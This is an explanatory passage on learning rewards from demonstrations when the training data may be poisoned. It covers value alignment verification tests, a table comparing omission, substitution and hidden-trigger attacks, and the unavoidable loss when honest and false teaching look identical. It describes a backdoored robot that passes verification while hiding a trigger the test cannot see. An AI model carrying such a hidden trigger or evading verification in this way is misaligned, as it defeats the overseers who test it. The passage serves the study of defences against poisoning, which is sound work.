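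In a second experiment, a small language model learned to answer arithmetic questions using five tools. Each demonstrator could use only one of the tools correctly. The learned model preferred a fully correct answer to a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for maximum-entropy IRL and the 50% that guessing would give.

None of these demonstrators was hostile, and the guarantees depend on the declared limits. If nobody knows the limits, the paper suggests starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring validation performance, which requires validation data that the attacker hasn't altered. The learner also gets no clear warning when a limit is false, because in the paper's formulation a constant reward satisfies every limit, so the feasible set is never empty, even when demonstrators contradict each other.

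### Testing the learner afterwards

A person can test what the learner has learned instead of protecting the training data. Brown and colleagues compare their method, value alignment verification, to a driving test, with a few questions that work for any robot. The exact version requires the tester to know the true reward. It also assumes that the robot acts optimally for some reward that is linear in features the robot and the tester share.

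The test checks whether the robot's weights satisfy the strict inequalities that rule out harmful ties. The tester can inspect the robot's weights, work them out from its rewards or values in a few states, or ask which of two trajectories it prefers. In the six-cell grid with weights of (−1, −4), two questions are enough:

- Starting in the bottom left, does the robot prefer going straight up to bumping into the wall first?
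- Starting in the top right, does it prefer the detour to the short cut?

Two correct answers imply w₀ < 0 and w₁ < 2.539w₀. Two comparisons were also enough in Brown and colleagues' example, a grid in which the robot must reach a goal without entering the water.

If the tester can only watch what the robot does, and can't assume that it optimises any reward, no finite number of observations is enough for certainty. A robot that moves at random in the six-cell grid has a 1 in 1,024 chance of choosing correctly in all five non-terminal cells. More observations make this less likely but can't rule it out. Among practical tests based on single actions, one that used SCOT to choose the states was the most accurate in Brown and colleagues' random grids, and was nearly perfect.

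Another version of the test is for people who can't write down their reward. It uses their answers to comparisons as the test. In a driving simulator with a simulated person, the best tests judged every reward correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. In a small pilot study with real people's answers, the test was 72% accurate.

Brown and colleagues don't discuss poisoning, but the definitions imply how the two questions would deal with the attacks described earlier.

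| What went wrong | What the robot learned | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Omission of the top-right path | (−1, −1.5) | fails |
| Omission of the top-right path | (−1, −3) | passes, and acts correctly in this grid |
| Substitution of a false top-right path | any weights strictly between the two bounds | fails |
| Hidden trigger | (−1, −4), plus 5 for a grey cell with a mark on it | passes |

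The last robot behaves perfectly until someone puts a mark on the grey cell. It then walks into the cell and stays there, which loses 32.9 when it starts from the top right. The test misses this because the mark isn't one of the features the robot and the tester share. A tester who suspected a mark could add it as a feature and ask about it, but the method doesn't help find triggers nobody has thought of.

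The test catches harmful omissions and substitutions only if the tester's answers come from a clean source. If someone derives those answers from the same corrupted demonstrations, the robot will give the same answers and pass. When the source is clean, the two questions in effect repeat the top-right lesson through a channel the attacker hasn't reached.

A pass also applies only to the environment that the questions cover. The robot with weights of (−1, −3) would take the wrong route in the grid with the longer detour. The tester can cover both grids by asking about the longer detour instead, because preferring it implies the stricter condition, w₁ < 3.786w₀. Brown and colleagues prove that two test environments are enough to verify approximate alignment in every environment with the same states and reward, but the tester must be able to build any environment and see the robot's complete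 policy in it.

### When honest and false teaching look the same

A learner can receive the same two-path lesson in two different cases. In the first, the teacher is honest and has weights of (−1, −1.5), and SCOT chooses the lesson. In the second, the teacher has weights of (−1, −4), and an attacker has replaced her top-right path. Because the data are identical, no analysis of them can distinguish the two cases, and any learner must behave the same way in both.

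Some loss is then unavoidable. From the top right, taking the detour loses 0.94 if the teaching was honest, and taking the short cut loses 1.31 if it was false. A learner can hedge by choosing between them at random. Taking the detour 58% of the time gives an average loss of 0.55 in either case, and no algorithm can guarantee less from these data alone. More copies don't help if the attacker can replace all of them.

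To do better, the learner needs information that distinguishes the two cases, such as a limit on the number of false demonstrations, a true bound on how badly the demonstrator acts, or data from a source the attacker can't reach. A single trusted answer can be enough if it concerns a choice on which the two teachers differ. For example, asking the real teacher whether she prefers the detour or the short cut reduces the loss to zero. Trusted demonstrations from every other cell wouldn't help, because the two teachers act alike there.
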